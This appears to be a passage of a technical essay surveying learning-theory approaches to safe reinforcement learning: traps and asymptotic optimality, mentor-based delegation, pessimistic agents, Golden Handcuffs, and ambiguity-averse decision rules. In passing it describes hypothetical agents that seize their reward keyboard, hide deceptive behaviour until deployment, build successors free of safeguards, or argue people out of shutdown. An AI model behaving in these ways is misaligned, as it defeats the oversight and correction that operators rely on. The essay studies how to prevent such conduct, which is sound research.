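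The construction works only if the agent values future rewards. An agent that values only the next reward ignores the threat of hell, and AIXI with such a short horizon succeeds at predicting sequences. The original proof also requires the average over all environments to be an environment itself. Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, removes that requirement by giving each environment a twin that behaves identically while the agent follows π and punishes any departure from it, and by putting most of the weight on the twins.

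The dogmatic language for ε = 0.01 needs only about 7 extra bits to run a program written in a standard language, so allowing only languages that can easily imitate the standard one would not exclude it. One could also limit the number of extra bits the standard language needs to run programs written in the other language. This would exclude complicated policies, but Leike and Hutter object that someone still has to choose the standard.

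This matters for designer-belief optimality because the agent and its designers can hold different universal priors. Leike and Hutter prove that for any universal prior the designers might hold, there is another under which AIXI gets almost the lowest score any policy could get by the designers' prior. Both priors give positive weight to every computable environment. An agent can therefore have the true environment in its model and maximise expected utility perfectly under its own prior, and its designers can still have good reason not to switch it on.

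Dominance, the test that ruled out maize for the farmer, does not help either. Leike and Hutter show that every policy is undominated over the class of all computable environments. If another policy dominated a policy π, the two would have to act differently after some history that both can reach. But there is a computable environment that reproduces that history, then gives reward 1 forever if the agent acts as π does and 0 forever otherwise. π does better in that environment, so the other policy does not dominate it. The same argument applies to a policy that seeks out harm at every step, so dominance cannot rule out even that policy.

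### An agent that has to try everything

One remaining standard, asymptotic optimality, does not depend on the prior. It requires that, in every computable environment, the gap between the agent's expected future reward and the best achievable from its current situation shrinks to zero. In the strong version the gap itself goes to zero with probability 1, and in the weak version its average over time does. This is less demanding than learnability, because it compares the agent only with what is still possible. An agent that has gone to hell meets the standard, since no other policy would do better there. Leike and Hutter already doubted that this was a good goal, because BayesExp, an algorithm that achieves the weak version, must sometimes explore in ways it predicts are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous.

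Cohen and colleagues prove that the problem is general. Their one assumption about the true environment, called No Heaven, is that the agent's expected future reward never approaches the maximum. For a strongly asymptotically optimal agent, every conceivable event then either happens or becomes inaccessible, with probability 1. An event is inaccessible if recognisable opportunities to bring it about with at least some fixed probability eventually stop recurring. If the event is the agent's destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or unable to destroy itself. They call the second outcome incapacitation because an advanced agent in the real world would have to lose much of its power before it could no longer harm itself.

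The proof first shows that the agent must try everything. Take any computable plan, such as "walk to the edge and jump", and any recognisable situation that keeps recurring. Suppose the agent carries out the plan in that situation only, say, five times. There is another computable environment that is identical to the true one except that the sixth attempt brings maximal reward forever. The agent never makes a sixth attempt, so it sees and does the same things in both environments. In the second, it keeps passing up maximal reward, while the No Heaven assumption keeps the reward it can actually expect below the maximum. The gap never closes, so the agent is not asymptotically optimal in that environment, which contradicts the assumption that it is. The agent must therefore carry out the plan infinitely often.

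If a plan remains available and each attempt has at least a 0.001 probability of destroying the agent, the agent survives 10,000 attempts with probability at most about 0.00005. The number of attempts has no limit, so the probability of survival approaches zero. The slightly weaker result for weakly asymptotically optimal agents is that either the agent is destroyed or destruction stops being regularly accessible.

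The theorem doesn't limit how long the agent might survive and be useful before it is destroyed. It also assumes that the agent must be optimal in every computable environment. If designers exclude the environment where the sixth jump leads to heaven, the proof no longer applies, but their agent has no guarantee in that environment. As a child, one of the three researchers wondered whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tried it, but it bothered him that he might be missing a huge opportunity every day.

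A Bayes-optimal agent can make the same choice. In one of Cohen and colleagues' examples, a safe action always pays 1/2. A second action pays 0 until some unknown time and 1 from then on, and the agent assigns a probability of 1/2 to it never paying. With γ = 0.9, trying the second action at the start and returning to the safe one if it fails is worth 0.5875, against 0.5 for never trying. If the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, the probability that it will never pay rises to 102/103. Another attempt is then worth at most about 0.455, so the agent stops exploring for good. If the second action starts paying at step 200, the agent keeps earning 1/2 per step forever when it could earn 1. Cohen and colleagues consider this behaviour reasonable, given what happens to agents that never stop exploring.

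### Should an agent have a guarantee at all?

In 2018, Kosoy published a research agenda that based AI alignment on learning theory and sought to define intelligence using regret bounds. Jessica Taylor, another alignment researcher, objected in the comments. In a later post, *Computational complexity of RL with traps*, Kosoy says the question between them was whether to define intelligence by some kind of diminishing regret or just by Bayes-optimality.

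Kosoy raised the example of the panel with the one-minute limit and asked Taylor what assumption about the world would exclude one of its two versions, since no learnable class can contain both. Taylor would exclude neither, and proposed giving up asymptotic optimality instead. The agent would maximise expected utility under a fixed prior, as AIXI does, with no guarantee of doing well across a broad class of environments. Taylor granted that the right prior is hard to write down and that learning theory might help people find it, but did not expect the theory to produce an algorithm that anyone should trust with big decisions. Taylor thought asymptotic optimality was suitable for bounded problems but not for steering a civilisation.

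Taylor mainly worried about what a learner must do to get its guarantee. Kosoy had pointed out that learning algorithms need not rely on blind trial and error. In posterior sampling, which is Thompson sampling applied to whole environments, the agent picks an environment at random according to its current beliefs and acts for a while as if it were the true one. It never has to test what its beliefs already rule out. Taylor asked what would happen if the agent assigned a 5% probability to nuclear war being good, for instance because war would eliminate other destructive technologies for a long time. The agent would then have a 5% chance of starting a war in each learning period. If its beliefs stayed the same, it would be more likely than not to start one within 14 periods.

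Kosoy expected such an agent to drop the hypothesis that favours war first, because the agent's initial, peaceful policy loses value much faster if that hypothesis is true. The agent would then remain peaceful, but it would have set aside a hypothesis without evidence against it, so it would have no guarantee if that hypothesis were true. Kosoy offered this only as an idea that might be made precise.

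Kosoy also argued for a guarantee from the evolution of intelligence. Intelligent animals outcompete animals that rely on instinct, and general intelligence evolved in a narrow range of conditions yet works far outside them. Both facts are easier to explain if intelligence is effective in most environments, not just on average over a very broad collection of them. Taylor answered that evolution selects, from many priors, those that do well in our world, so an animal's success does not require a guarantee. Taylor conceded that Bayesianism alone does not explain why any simple prior does well in our universe, and that this needs an explanation.

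Kosoy also argued that Bayesian agents with simple priors often do very badly in particular worlds because of a problem, which Kosoy called "Bayesian paranoia". An agent that finds it plausible that lifting its left arm will send it to hell never lifts the arm, so nothing it sees changes its belief. If the agent would gain 0.01 by lifting the arm safely and lose 0.5 by going to hell, it keeps the arm down whenever it gives hell a probability above about 2%. The agent's prior is a small version of Leike and Hutter's dogmatic prior.

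Paranoia is a strong objection to a prior that nobody has examined. It is a weaker objection to designer-belief optimality, because designers who think the arm is harmless have no reason to install an agent that fears it. If the designers share the fear, keeping the arm down is the right policy by their beliefs. In practice, though, designers may have to substitute a simple prior for beliefs they can't write out, and they can't check that prior for every groundless fear.

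Kosoy added that some optimism has a good track record. The scientists who first experimented with electricity, magnetism and chemical reactions arguably did not know enough physics to be sure they would not destroy the world, but there were few other ways to make progress. Kosoy could recall only two serious scares over physics experiments. One was Edward Teller's suggestion that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere, and the other concerned the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider. In both cases, physicists already knew enough to name a specific danger. This record is weaker evidence than it looks, because if an early experiment had destroyed civilisation, nobody would be left to record it.

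### How has humanity avoided traps?

The two also disagreed about why humanity has survived so far. Kosoy hypothesized that people live in a fairly forgiving environment and at some level know it. One person or a small group can't easily lead all of humanity into a trap, and many people rarely try the same unusual policy at once. On this view, human history is roughly like a series of episodes, each lasting one lifetime, in which later people learn from earlier people's mistakes. Kosoy noted that this is not encouraging about AI, because AI might let a small group do what previously took everyone.

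Taylor thought that people avoid traps by thinking, and cited the ban on ozone-damaging chemicals and the avoidance of nuclear war. Nobody is born with the scientific and political knowledge that the ozone problem required, or could discover it alone in a lifetime. Kosoy replied that inheriting knowledge from earlier generations is what the hypothesis describes. Kosoy also doubted that the ozone case counted for much, because the chemicals did not let a small group destroy humanity and, as far as Kosoy knew, governments acted only after some damage was visible.

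Kosoy then pointed to evolution, in which billions of years of random mutation have not produced a gene that ended all life. Taylor answered that most species have gone extinct, and that an outcome in which 99% of people die would be terrible even if the survivors could rebuild.

Kosoy suggested a more refined assumption, in which the world comes in layers and studying one layer teaches an agent enough to explore the next safely. On this view, people can learn that nuclear war is a bad idea without starting one. Taylor found the approach interesting but did not believe that our world reliably works this way, and objected to treating an algorithm as safe because it handles such worlds. When Kosoy sketched a prior that favours environments where learning goes well, Taylor called it "a hack" because it assumed that learning goes well in general, when designers ought to use the specific reasons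 why it goes well in some parts of the world.

A commenter on Kosoy's 2023 update, *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda Status 2023*, describes a process that is compatible with both views. A species learns about cliffs when some of its members fall off them, and the survivors' descendants inherit a fear of heights. Scientists can do better, because a theory that predicts a trap usually also predicts something harmless, which they can test first. This works only if the universe is regular enough for small experiments to reveal large dangers.

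Cohen and colleagues' theorem, published two years after the exchange, supports Taylor's suspicion of agents that must become optimal everywhere. It does not refute Kosoy, who wanted regret to vanish only in a restricted class of environments, as the agent becomes more patient. Kosoy also counted regret from the beginning, so an agent in hell would fail the test. The remaining dispute is whether our world belongs to a class that an agent can learn without disaster. If it doesn't, a proof about that class gives the designers no guarantee.

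### The difficulty of computing the best gamble

In later notes, Kosoy moved partway towards Taylor's position, writing that when a prior contains traps, the only obvious natural requirement is to approximate Bayes-optimality. But the agent also has to be able to compute its policy. Without traps, posterior sampling approaches Bayes-optimality as the agent grows more patient, and it runs in reasonable time if the prior is a short list of small Markov decision processes. If there are traps, however, an agent that uses posterior sampling is almost bound to walk into each of them eventually.

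*Computational complexity of RL with traps* first left open whether any efficient algorithm could do better, and Kosoy then added the answer. The problem is NP-hard even if every environment on the list is deterministic. There is a constant c such that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can always come within c/N of the best expected utility, where N is the number of environments.

An example shows where the difficulty comes from. An agent walks down a corridor of 100 rooms, each with a left and a right door. In each environment, three doors in three different rooms lead to heaven. Every other door leads to the next room, except in the last room, where it leads to hell. The agent sees only the room number, so its policy amounts to a list of 100 doors, one for each room. The prior gives equal weight to N environments. A perfect list contains at least one door to heaven in every environment,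 and finding such a list is 3-satisfiability, a standard NP-complete problem. There are about 10³⁰ lists to search.

If a perfect list exists, a very patient agent can expect a utility close to 1. A list that fails in a single environment lowers this by only 1/N, which is small when N is large, but the agent is certain to reach hell if that environment is the true one. Choosing doors at random reaches heaven in seven-eighths of the environments on average. A theorem Johan Håstad proved in 1997 implies that, unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a noticeably better fraction, even when a perfect list exists. This result covers the worst case, and a real agent's problem may have structure that makes it easier. But the designers would have to identify that structure before they could say how close their agent comes to the optimum.

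Kosoy reports that checking whether a given prior is learnable is also NP-hard, and proposes looking for special cases that are easier to recognise. In one such case, each hypothesis comes with a list of actions that are safe if it is true. The agent explores using only actions that are safe under every hypothesis it still considers possible. What it learns may rule out some hypotheses and so give it more safe actions, and it continues until it has found a good policy or can go no further. An efficient algorithm can determine in advance whether this will succeed. Kosoy's rule of thumb is to be optimistic about uncertainty that can be resolved with little loss and pessimistic about uncertainty that can be resolved only with a large loss. If the panel has a perfectly reliable sensor, the agent reads it once and presses the right button. Without a sensor, neither press is safe under both hypotheses,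 so the agent cannot begin. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* acknowledges that what an agent should do in such a case remains "a big open question".

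## Can a mentor and built-in pessimism restore a guarantee?

A mentor is a human or a trusted policy that can take over a decision from the agent. An agent at the panel without a sensor can still choose safely if it has a mentor who knows the buttons. It lets the mentor choose first, watches which button the mentor presses, and presses the same one from then on. Several researchers have worked out what guarantees hold for an agent with a mentor, and some of them also make the agent pessimistic about anything new.

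### An advisor who avoids traps

In delegative reinforcement learning, the agent in each round either acts or delegates to the mentor, whom Kosoy calls the advisor. The advisor's action has the same effect as if the agent had taken it. Kosoy requires the advisor never to enter a trap, and in every situation to have more than some small probability ε of taking an action that is best in the long run. The advisor can otherwise perform badly. If the environment is a row of harmless slot machines, an advisor who pulls levers at random qualifies, and an agent that always delegates earns no more than that advisor does.

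The agent starts with a list of N hypotheses, each of which describes both the environment and the advisor's habits. It uses posterior sampling, which means it draws one hypothesis from its beliefs and acts on it for a while. Before each action, it checks every hypothesis still on its list. If any implies that the advisor would never take this action here, the agent delegates to the advisor. An action the advisor might take cannot lead into a trap, so the agent is safe as long as the true hypothesis stays on the list. The agent drops hypotheses whose probability falls below a threshold η, and the chance of ever dropping the true one is at most about N·η. With 10 hypotheses and a threshold of 0.0001, that is 0.1%.

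*My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety* at first described this agent as restricted to actions it has seen the human take. Kosoy corrected this, explaining that the agent restricts itself to actions it is fairly confident the human could take. A single demonstration can therefore support decisions in many situations the human has never faced.

The regret bound shrinks in proportion to (1 − γ)^(1/4), where γ is the discount factor, and the number of delegations grows as (1 − γ)^(−1/4). If γ rises from 0.9999 to 0.99999999, the agent looks 10,000 times further ahead, its regret bound falls by a factor of 10, and it delegates only about 10 times as often. But the bound also contains a factor of at least N^(3/2), which is 1,000 for N = 100 hypotheses. Even if the other constants are small, 1 − γ has to be below about 10⁻¹² for the bound to be informative. Kosoy bounds the average regret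 over the hypotheses and then multiplies by N to cover the worst of them. This is the same step as in the ε/w bound, with a weight of 1/N for the true environment.

### No worse than leaving it to the user

In 2021 Kosoy proposed a standard that compares the agent with its user instead of with the best possible policy. Under this "Hippocratic principle", an AI should not make things worse than if the user had handled them alone, as judged by the user's own beliefs. The formal version looks at each possible universe and requires, whenever one measures the outcome, that

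the average over universes of max(0, user's result alone − result with the AI) is at most ε.

The average uses the AI's prior, and ε is a small number. Because of the max, a gain in one universe does not offset a loss in another. Suppose the user would gain 10 from an AI in one universe and lose 1 in another, equally likely universe. The average gain is 4.5, so an ordinary Bayesian designer would switch the AI on, but the Hippocratic measure is 0.5, so with ε = 0.1 the AI fails.

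An AI can always meet the standard by delegating everything. Kosoy sketched a way to do more, in which the user regularly reports how likely they are to succeed or fail by each future date. The AI considers what the user might do over, say, the next hour, and chooses at random among the 10% of those continuations that lead to the most hopeful reports. But a report can be hopeful because something has corrupted it, as in a commenter's example of a user who eats a cannabis brownie and becomes very optimistic. If the user alone would corrupt the report with probability 0.1%, the AI does so with probability at most 0.1%/10%, or 1%. If the rest of the hour's work is worth more than that extra risk, the user is better off, and the AI can do the same for the next hour.

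The period has to be short, such as an hour, because users mostly want help with tasks they expect to fail at. Someone may expect a 90% chance of failing eventually but almost no chance of failing within the hour. Corruption counts as failure. Kosoy later replaced this sketch with a corrected version, and conceded that such an AI might lose to an unaligned one without that constraint.

The principle gives designers a simple argument for switching an agent on. If they believe it is Hippocratic, their own beliefs imply that running it is at least as good as continuing to look for a better design. However, the baseline can be bad. If the user is about to press the wrong button, an agent that doesn't intervene is still Hippocratic.

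### Counting every chance of catastrophe

Kosoy's agent needs a finite list of hypotheses that includes the truth. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2025) uses no prior over environments. In each round, the agent sees an input, such as an X-ray, and either acts or asks the mentor. Its payoff is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, given that none has happened yet, and its score is the product of its payoffs. An agent that is 99.9% safe in each of 1,000 rounds gets through all of them with probability 0.37. The agent's regret is the logarithm of the mentor's score minus the logarithm of its own, so a regret of 0.01 means that its chance of getting through every round is about 99% of the mentor's.

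Standard learning theory requires only that the average regret per round go to zero. By that measure, a learner that makes 1,000 mistakes in a million rounds is doing well. But if each mistake has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, the learner has only a 0.004% chance of avoiding one. Plaut and colleagues therefore require the total regret to go to zero as the planned run gets longer, which is possible only because the agent is more careful when it has more rounds ahead of it.

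The agent never sees its payoffs, because in real life people see whether a catastrophe happened but not how likely it was. It learns only from the mentor's choices, so it needs a way to apply them to new inputs. Plaut and colleagues assume "local generalization", which means that if the agent takes the mentor's action for one input and uses it on a second, its probability of avoiding catastrophe differs from what the mentor's own choice on the second input would give by at most L times the distance between the inputs. For example, if a doctor ignores a 3 mm spot on an X-ray, ignoring a similar 3.1 mm spot is probably safe too.

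Even with this assumption and a mentor who is never wrong, an agent that asks in a shrinking share of rounds is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case. The proof divides the numbers from 0 to 1 into equal sections and tosses a coin for each section to decide which of two actions is right there. The wrong action is harmless at the edges of a section and riskiest in the middle, so the agent learns nothing about one section by asking about another. Suppose L is 1 and the agent asks 1,000 questions in a million rounds, with about 31,600 sections. It asks about at most 3% of the sections and guesses wrongly half the time in the others. Each wrong guess has an average risk of about 8 in a million, but the agent makes nearly 500,000 of them, so its chance of avoiding a catastrophe is about 2%.

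The coin tosses make the mentor's policy impossible to learn. Plaut and colleagues show that the agent can succeed if the policy belongs to a class that a learner could master when mistakes are harmless. Classes with a finite Littlestone dimension meet this condition. The dimension is the largest number of mistakes an adversary can force on the best possible learner. The policy of operating on every spot above a certain size does not belong to such a class, because an adversary can keep presenting sizes ever closer to the cut-off. But the agent only has to learn the cut-off, and it can do so if the inputs are spread out enough.

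The algorithm gives weights to candidate policies and follows one drawn according to those weights. At random, it occasionally asks the mentor what to do and uses the answer to update the weights. It also asks whenever the current input is too far from every earlier input for which the mentor chose the proposed action. The updates limit how many mistakes the agent makes, and the distance rule limits how much risk each one adds. If L is 1, the distance limit is 0.00001 and the agent makes 200 mistakes, the mistakes add at most 0.002 to the total risk.

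Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, extend this to an agent that must also earn rewards and whose actions determine which situations it meets next. They prove that its average reward approaches the mentor's, while the share of rounds in which it asks for help goes to zero. This holds even when there are infinitely many possible states and mistakes can be permanent. The proof relies on the agent never seeing its payoffs. Its behaviour is therefore the same whatever counts as a catastrophe, so the safety guarantee covers every definition of catastrophe that satisfies local generalization. Some of these definitions depend on the probability of moving from one state to another. An agent that is nearly as safe as the mentor under all of them has to visit nearly the same states, so it collects nearly the same reward.

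The drawback is that the agent can take a very long time to reach the point where it rarely asks for help. If n numbers describe an input, the share of rounds with a question shrinks as T^(−1/(2n+2)) over T rounds. Leaving constants aside, that share is 0.001 after a trillion rounds if n is 1, but 0.28 if n is 10, and with n = 10 it takes 10⁴⁴ rounds to get down to 0.01. An X-ray image consists of far more than ten numbers, so someone has to find a much shorter description that still puts similar cases close together. Plaut and colleagues answer that the agent doesn't need the description, only a way to tell how far the current case is from earlier ones. They admit that it is an open question whether existing methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs measure the right distance.

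Kosoy's agent can do much better than its advisor, because it knows the reward in each state and needs the advisor only to show which actions are safe. Plaut and colleagues guarantee only that their agent does about as well as its mentor, but the mentor never has to act optimally. A later paper Plaut co-wrote, *Learning When Not to Learn* (2025), studies when a learner should abstain if rewards are unbounded.

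### An agent that plans for the worst plausible world

Cohen and Hutter, who proved with a third researcher that an asymptotically optimal agent must try everything, have also designed an agent that avoids trying new things. The agent in their paper *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) is a Bayesian with a prior over a countable set of world-models. At each step it takes the models in order of current probability, starting with the most probable, until their combined probability exceeds β. It then chooses the policy whose worst expected reward among those models is highest. The agent therefore applies maximin to a set of environments that depends on its own beliefs.

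| World-model | Current probability | Reward from familiar plan | Reward from new plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 0.08 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.6 | 0.9 |

An ordinary Bayesian agent expects 0.83 from the new plan and 0.59 from the familiar one, so it tries the new plan. At β = 0.95, the pessimistic agent considers the first three models, finds that the new plan could yield 0, and stays with the familiar plan. At β = 0.85, it considers only the first two and tries the new plan.

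A pessimistic agent would rarely explore, so it can also ask a mentor for help. To decide whether to ask, it draws one world-model and one model of the mentor at random according to its beliefs, and calculates the reward that mentor would get in that world. It asks when this value exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random margin. For example, if the margin is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 2, and the mentor's value is 0.9 while the agent's is 0.5, the agent asks with probability 0.2. It also asks whenever every plan has a worst case of 0. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent's expected reward eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's and that the probability of asking goes to zero.

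Their safety theorem concerns events that have never happened before, such as the agent deleting a company's backups. Take any event E that a program can recognise within set limits on time and memory. The true environment μ then has a twin, μ_E, that behaves identically until E happens and gives zero reward forever afterwards. Until E happens, no evidence can favour one over the other. As long as the twin is among the agent's top models, causing E has a worst case of 0, so the agent either does something else or asks the mentor. The probability that the agent is ever the first to cause E is at most

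(1 − β)/w(μ_E),

where w(μ_E) is the twin's prior weight. Nobody has to tell the agent what E is, because the theorem holds for every event simple enough to have a twin in the prior. Leike used similar twins to show how a bad prior can keep AIXI obeying a foolish policy. Here they keep the agent within what has already happened, and the mentor provides a way out.

The guarantee requires a very high β. If the twin has a prior weight of 2⁻⁴⁰ and the designers want the probability of causing E to be at most 1%, then 1 − β can be at most about 9 × 10⁻¹⁵. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act alone at first, so that the true environment already has a high probability when the agent takes over. This helps, but it cannot change the ratio between the twin's weight and the true environment's. If that ratio is 2⁻²⁰, 1 − β still has to be below about 10⁻⁸, even if the agent is almost sure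 of the truth.

This weakens their informal argument that the agent would be more useful than its mentor. They argue that an agent with β = 0.99 would exploit any pattern it was 99% sure of, and that humans overlook many such patterns. An agent with 1 − β = 10⁻⁸ needs far stronger evidence. They do prove that the agent can outperform a mentor in one simple case. The mentor tosses a coin to choose between heads, which earns a reward of 1, and tails, which earns 1/2. The agent ends up choosing heads more than half the time, whatever β is.

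### One prior with a hell in it

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) gets a similar effect from an ordinary Bayesian agent with an unusual prior. The true rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent believes they could go as low as −L, for some large L. After a long run of good rewards, it therefore sees little to gain and much to lose from trying anything new. It hands control to a mentor whenever its expected value falls to −1. Suppose it expects a reward of 1 at every step, except that with probability q it enters a permanent hell where every reward is −L. Its expected value is then 1 − (L + 1)q, so with L = 999 it hands over once q reaches 0.002.

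The designers install this belief on purpose, knowing it is false because no reward will be negative. By their own beliefs, an agent with that prior can still be a better choice than one that shares their beliefs about rewards, because they doubt that the rewards will keep matching what they want.

The agent also hands control to a mentor at random, so that it can learn from good strategies it would not have tried. At step t it starts a stretch under the mentor with probability t^(−1/3), and the stretch lasts ln t/(6(1 − γ)) steps. At γ = 0.99, the mentor is in control about 70% of the time around the millionth step and about 4% around the trillionth.

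Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent's expected future reward comes within any fixed margin of the best mentor's in all but about T^(2/3) of the first T steps, up to small factors. But with a single mentor, L = 999 and a prior weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰ on the true environment, the bound on the average squared shortfall takes about 2 × 10²⁵ steps to drop below 1, which is the largest value that average could have anyway. The number of steps grows with the sixth power of L. The agent may learn much faster than the theorem guarantees.

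Like asymptotic optimality, this result compares the agent only with what is still possible at each step, a weakness Plaut and colleagues criticise in earlier work. Golden Handcuffs therefore depends on its separate safety theorem to keep the agent out of traps.

For an event E, let K(E) be the length in bits of the shortest program that recognises it. The theorem implies that if

L ≥ 2^(K(E) + C),

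where C is a constant that depends on the programming language, the agent never causes E unless a mentor has done so first. The prior gives weight to every computable environment, including one that behaves normally until a short program reports that E has happened and then pays −L forever. The shorter the program, the more weight that environment has. If L is large enough, the threat pushes the expected value of causing E below −1, so the agent does something else or hands over.

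Each extra bit of complexity doubles the L that designers need. A larger L also allows more interruptions, because the expected number of steps at which the agent hands over to the mentor for safety is at most L/(1 − γ) · ln(1/w), where w is the weight of the true environment. With the numbers above and γ = 0.99, this limit is about 7 million, however long the agent runs. If E takes 50 bits to recognise, L must be at least 10¹⁵ even if C is zero, and the limit rises to about 8 × 10¹⁸.

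### How the two designs compare

| | Pessimistic agent | Golden Handcuffs |
|---|---|---|
| World-models | Those that run within chosen limits on time and memory | All computable environments |
| Source of caution | Worst case among the most probable models | Possible losses down to −L in a single prior |
| Mentors | One | One or more |
| Performance | Matches the mentor eventually, with no stated rate | Close to the best mentor except in about T^(2/3) of T steps |
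| Causing a new event E first | Probability at most (1 − β)/w(μ_E) | Never, if L ≥ 2^(K(E) + C) |

Ebtekar and Cohen describe their agent as simpler and its safety bound as tighter, since the older bound gets weaker as the true environment gets more complex. The older theorem also assumes realizability, but the safety proof for Golden Handcuffs does not. If the true environment is missing from the prior, the agent still never causes a simple new event before a mentor does. However, it loses the guarantees about performance and about how often it hands over, so in the worst case it is safe but constantly asks for help.

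### When the mentor is out of their depth

All these results need a mentor who behaves well when called on. Plaut and colleagues say that a high-stakes application should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that without one, perhaps nobody should build the application. Cohen and Hutter don't require a mentor who can spot danger. A mentor who wouldn't recognise a disastrous sequence of actions may still never stumble into it, because the sequence may be too complicated. Their mentor therefore takes over and acts instead of approving or vetoing the agent's plans.

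But the agent may have changed the situation by the time it hands over control. A commenter on Kosoy's 2018 agenda described an AI that is halfway through building a nuclear reactor when it delegates to an advisor who doesn't understand reactors. An advisor who is sensible when acting alone could still do something disastrous at that point. Kosoy agreed that this was a problem and suggested that the advisor keep a diary of their reasoning. The agent would learn to keep one too, and since the advisor would never build a reactor without a written explanation, neither would the agent. The commenter thought this amounted to requiring the AI to be transparent, and Kosoy answered that the transparency would at least arise from the learning itself. Kosoy had not yet turned the idea into a theorem.

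Ebtekar and Cohen list the same difficulty among their limitations, because each mentor inherits whatever the agent and the other mentors have done. They also warn that the agent might build a successor without the handcuffs, and that a mentor might then be unable to stop the successor. Their theorem rules out building a successor, for a large enough L, if no mentor ever builds one and a short program can recognise when one is being built. But an agent could build one in many ways, and a program that recognises all of them may be long.

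Golden Handcuffs predicts that hand-overs will be more reliable than a shutdown button in one respect. If an agent learns that pressing the button leads people to dismantle it, it might try to talk them out of pressing it. In the paper's design, the agent's own falling expectations trigger the hand-over, so a mentor can take control even after a failure nobody foresaw.

### Complicated harms, old harms and harmless novelty

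Both safety theorems cover only events that a program can recognise, and their guarantees get weaker as that program gets longer. An event can depend on the whole history. For example, an agent may make a thousand ordinary payments that each have a precedent, but its total payments may pass a million dollars for the first time, which a very short program can check. Harm such as an agent's advice slowly making its users worse at judging evidence is much harder to cover, because nobody knows how to write a short program that recognises it.

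The protection weakens once mentors have caused E themselves. For the pessimistic agent, if the mentor has caused E and rewards have continued, the evidence has refuted the twin. In Golden Handcuffs, the protection weakens more gradually. If L is 1,000 times the minimum for E, the theorem rules out the agent causing E until mentors have caused it 36 times. An agent whose mentors have often cut corners is therefore not guaranteed to avoid doing the same.

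Many simple new events are harmless or good. Ebtekar and Cohen acknowledge that if no mentor can solve a certain problem and a short program can recognise a solution, an agent with a large L will not solve it either. They suggest using more capable or adventurous mentors, provided someone can verify that those mentors are safe. Reaching a particular time step can also count as an event. A very short program can recognise step 1,048,576 (2²⁰), so an agent with a large enough L hands over to a mentor at that step whatever else is happening.

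### Computation, and hypotheses that evidence cannot remove

Nobody can run Golden Handcuffs as defined, because no computer can calculate its prior. The pessimistic agent is computable in principle if its world-models are, but Cohen and Hutter say it is practical only for very simple sets of models. Avoiding Bayesian inference doesn't remove the computational problem. The first algorithm by Plaut and colleagues keeps a weight for every policy on a list that approximates the mentor's class. For a class of VC dimension 10 (a standard measure of complexity) and an accuracy of 0.001, the upper bound on the list's length is about 10⁴⁶ policies. They hope to replace the list with a few calls to an optimisation routine, as others have done for ordinary online learning. Ebtekar and Cohen point to evidence that neural networks behave somewhat like their ideal prior, so engineers might be able to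 train similar caution into them, but the theorem's guarantee would not cover the resulting agent.

Some harmful hypotheses predict everything the agent has seen as well as the truth does. Suppose that under one of them, all reward will stop unless the agent pays money into a certain account. If this hypothesis is among the pessimistic agent's top models, every plan without the payment has a worst case of 0, so the agent pays unless another top model predicts that paying is just as bad. With a high enough β, the top models include the twin, in which a first payment ends all reward. Every plan then has a worst case of 0, and the agent asks its mentor. But if the mentor has paid into that account before, that payment has already ruled out the twin, and the agent may pay.

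Cohen and Hutter discuss a similar case, in which an operator in Oxford types the agent's rewards on a keyboard. In one of the agent's models, reward is whatever number someone types, and in another, it is how satisfied the operator is. The two models have made identical predictions so far. A Bayesian agent might seize the keyboard to find out which is right. A pessimistic agent that considers both models would expect little reward from seizing it in the worst case, so it would leave the keyboard alone. Cohen and Hutter offer this only as an informal argument, and it fails if the second model has too little weight to be among the top models the agent considers.

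A critic of a related proposal worried that training could select a simple deceptive model that behaves well until deployment. Kosoy replied that under realizability, the deployed agent faces an environment drawn from the same prior as its training environments, so the model can't distinguish deployment from training and can't wait until deployment to misbehave. The critic accepted the logic but doubted that anyone could meet this condition with a competitive system.

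Realizability is doubtful for any real agent, because an agent cannot model a world bigger than itself. *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety* explains that Kosoy addresses this by letting a hypothesis describe only part of the world. For example, a hypothesis could specify that every odd-numbered bit in a sequence is 0 and leave the even-numbered bits unspecified.

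## What changes if beliefs are sets of probabilities?

Someone who knows only that every odd-numbered bit is 0 has no particular probability for the next even-numbered bit, because any value from 0 to 1 fits what they know. A Bayesian has to pick one anyway. *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (Ellsberg, 1961) uses an urn to show that many people bet as though they had not picked one. The urn holds 30 red balls and 60 black or yellow balls in an unknown proportion. Someone draws one ball, and a winning bet pays $100.

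| Bet | Lowest chance of winning | Highest chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Black | 0 | 2/3 |
| Red or yellow | 1/3 | 1 |
| Black or yellow | 2/3 | 2/3 |

People often prefer betting on red to betting on black, and also prefer "black or yellow" to "red or yellow". No prior fits both choices, because the first requires red to be more probable than black. In the second, yellow wins either way, so the choice requires black to be more probable than red. Together, these choices violate Savage's sure-thing principle, but many people kept to them after thinking it over, including Savage himself, according to Ellsberg.

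The older worst-case rules do not explain the pattern either. Maximin ranks all the bets equally because each can lose, and minimax regret cannot distinguish the two pairs because their regrets are the same. Ellsberg suggested that people also consider a bet's lowest expected payoff across the distributions they find reasonable. If winning is worth 6 and losing 0, those minimums are 2 for red, 0 for black, 2 for "red or yellow" and 4 for "black or yellow", which matches the common choices.

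### From one prior to all of them

Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, which a journal published in 1989, turned this idea into a complete decision rule:

choose π to maximise the minimum, over all p in C, of the expected utility of π under p.

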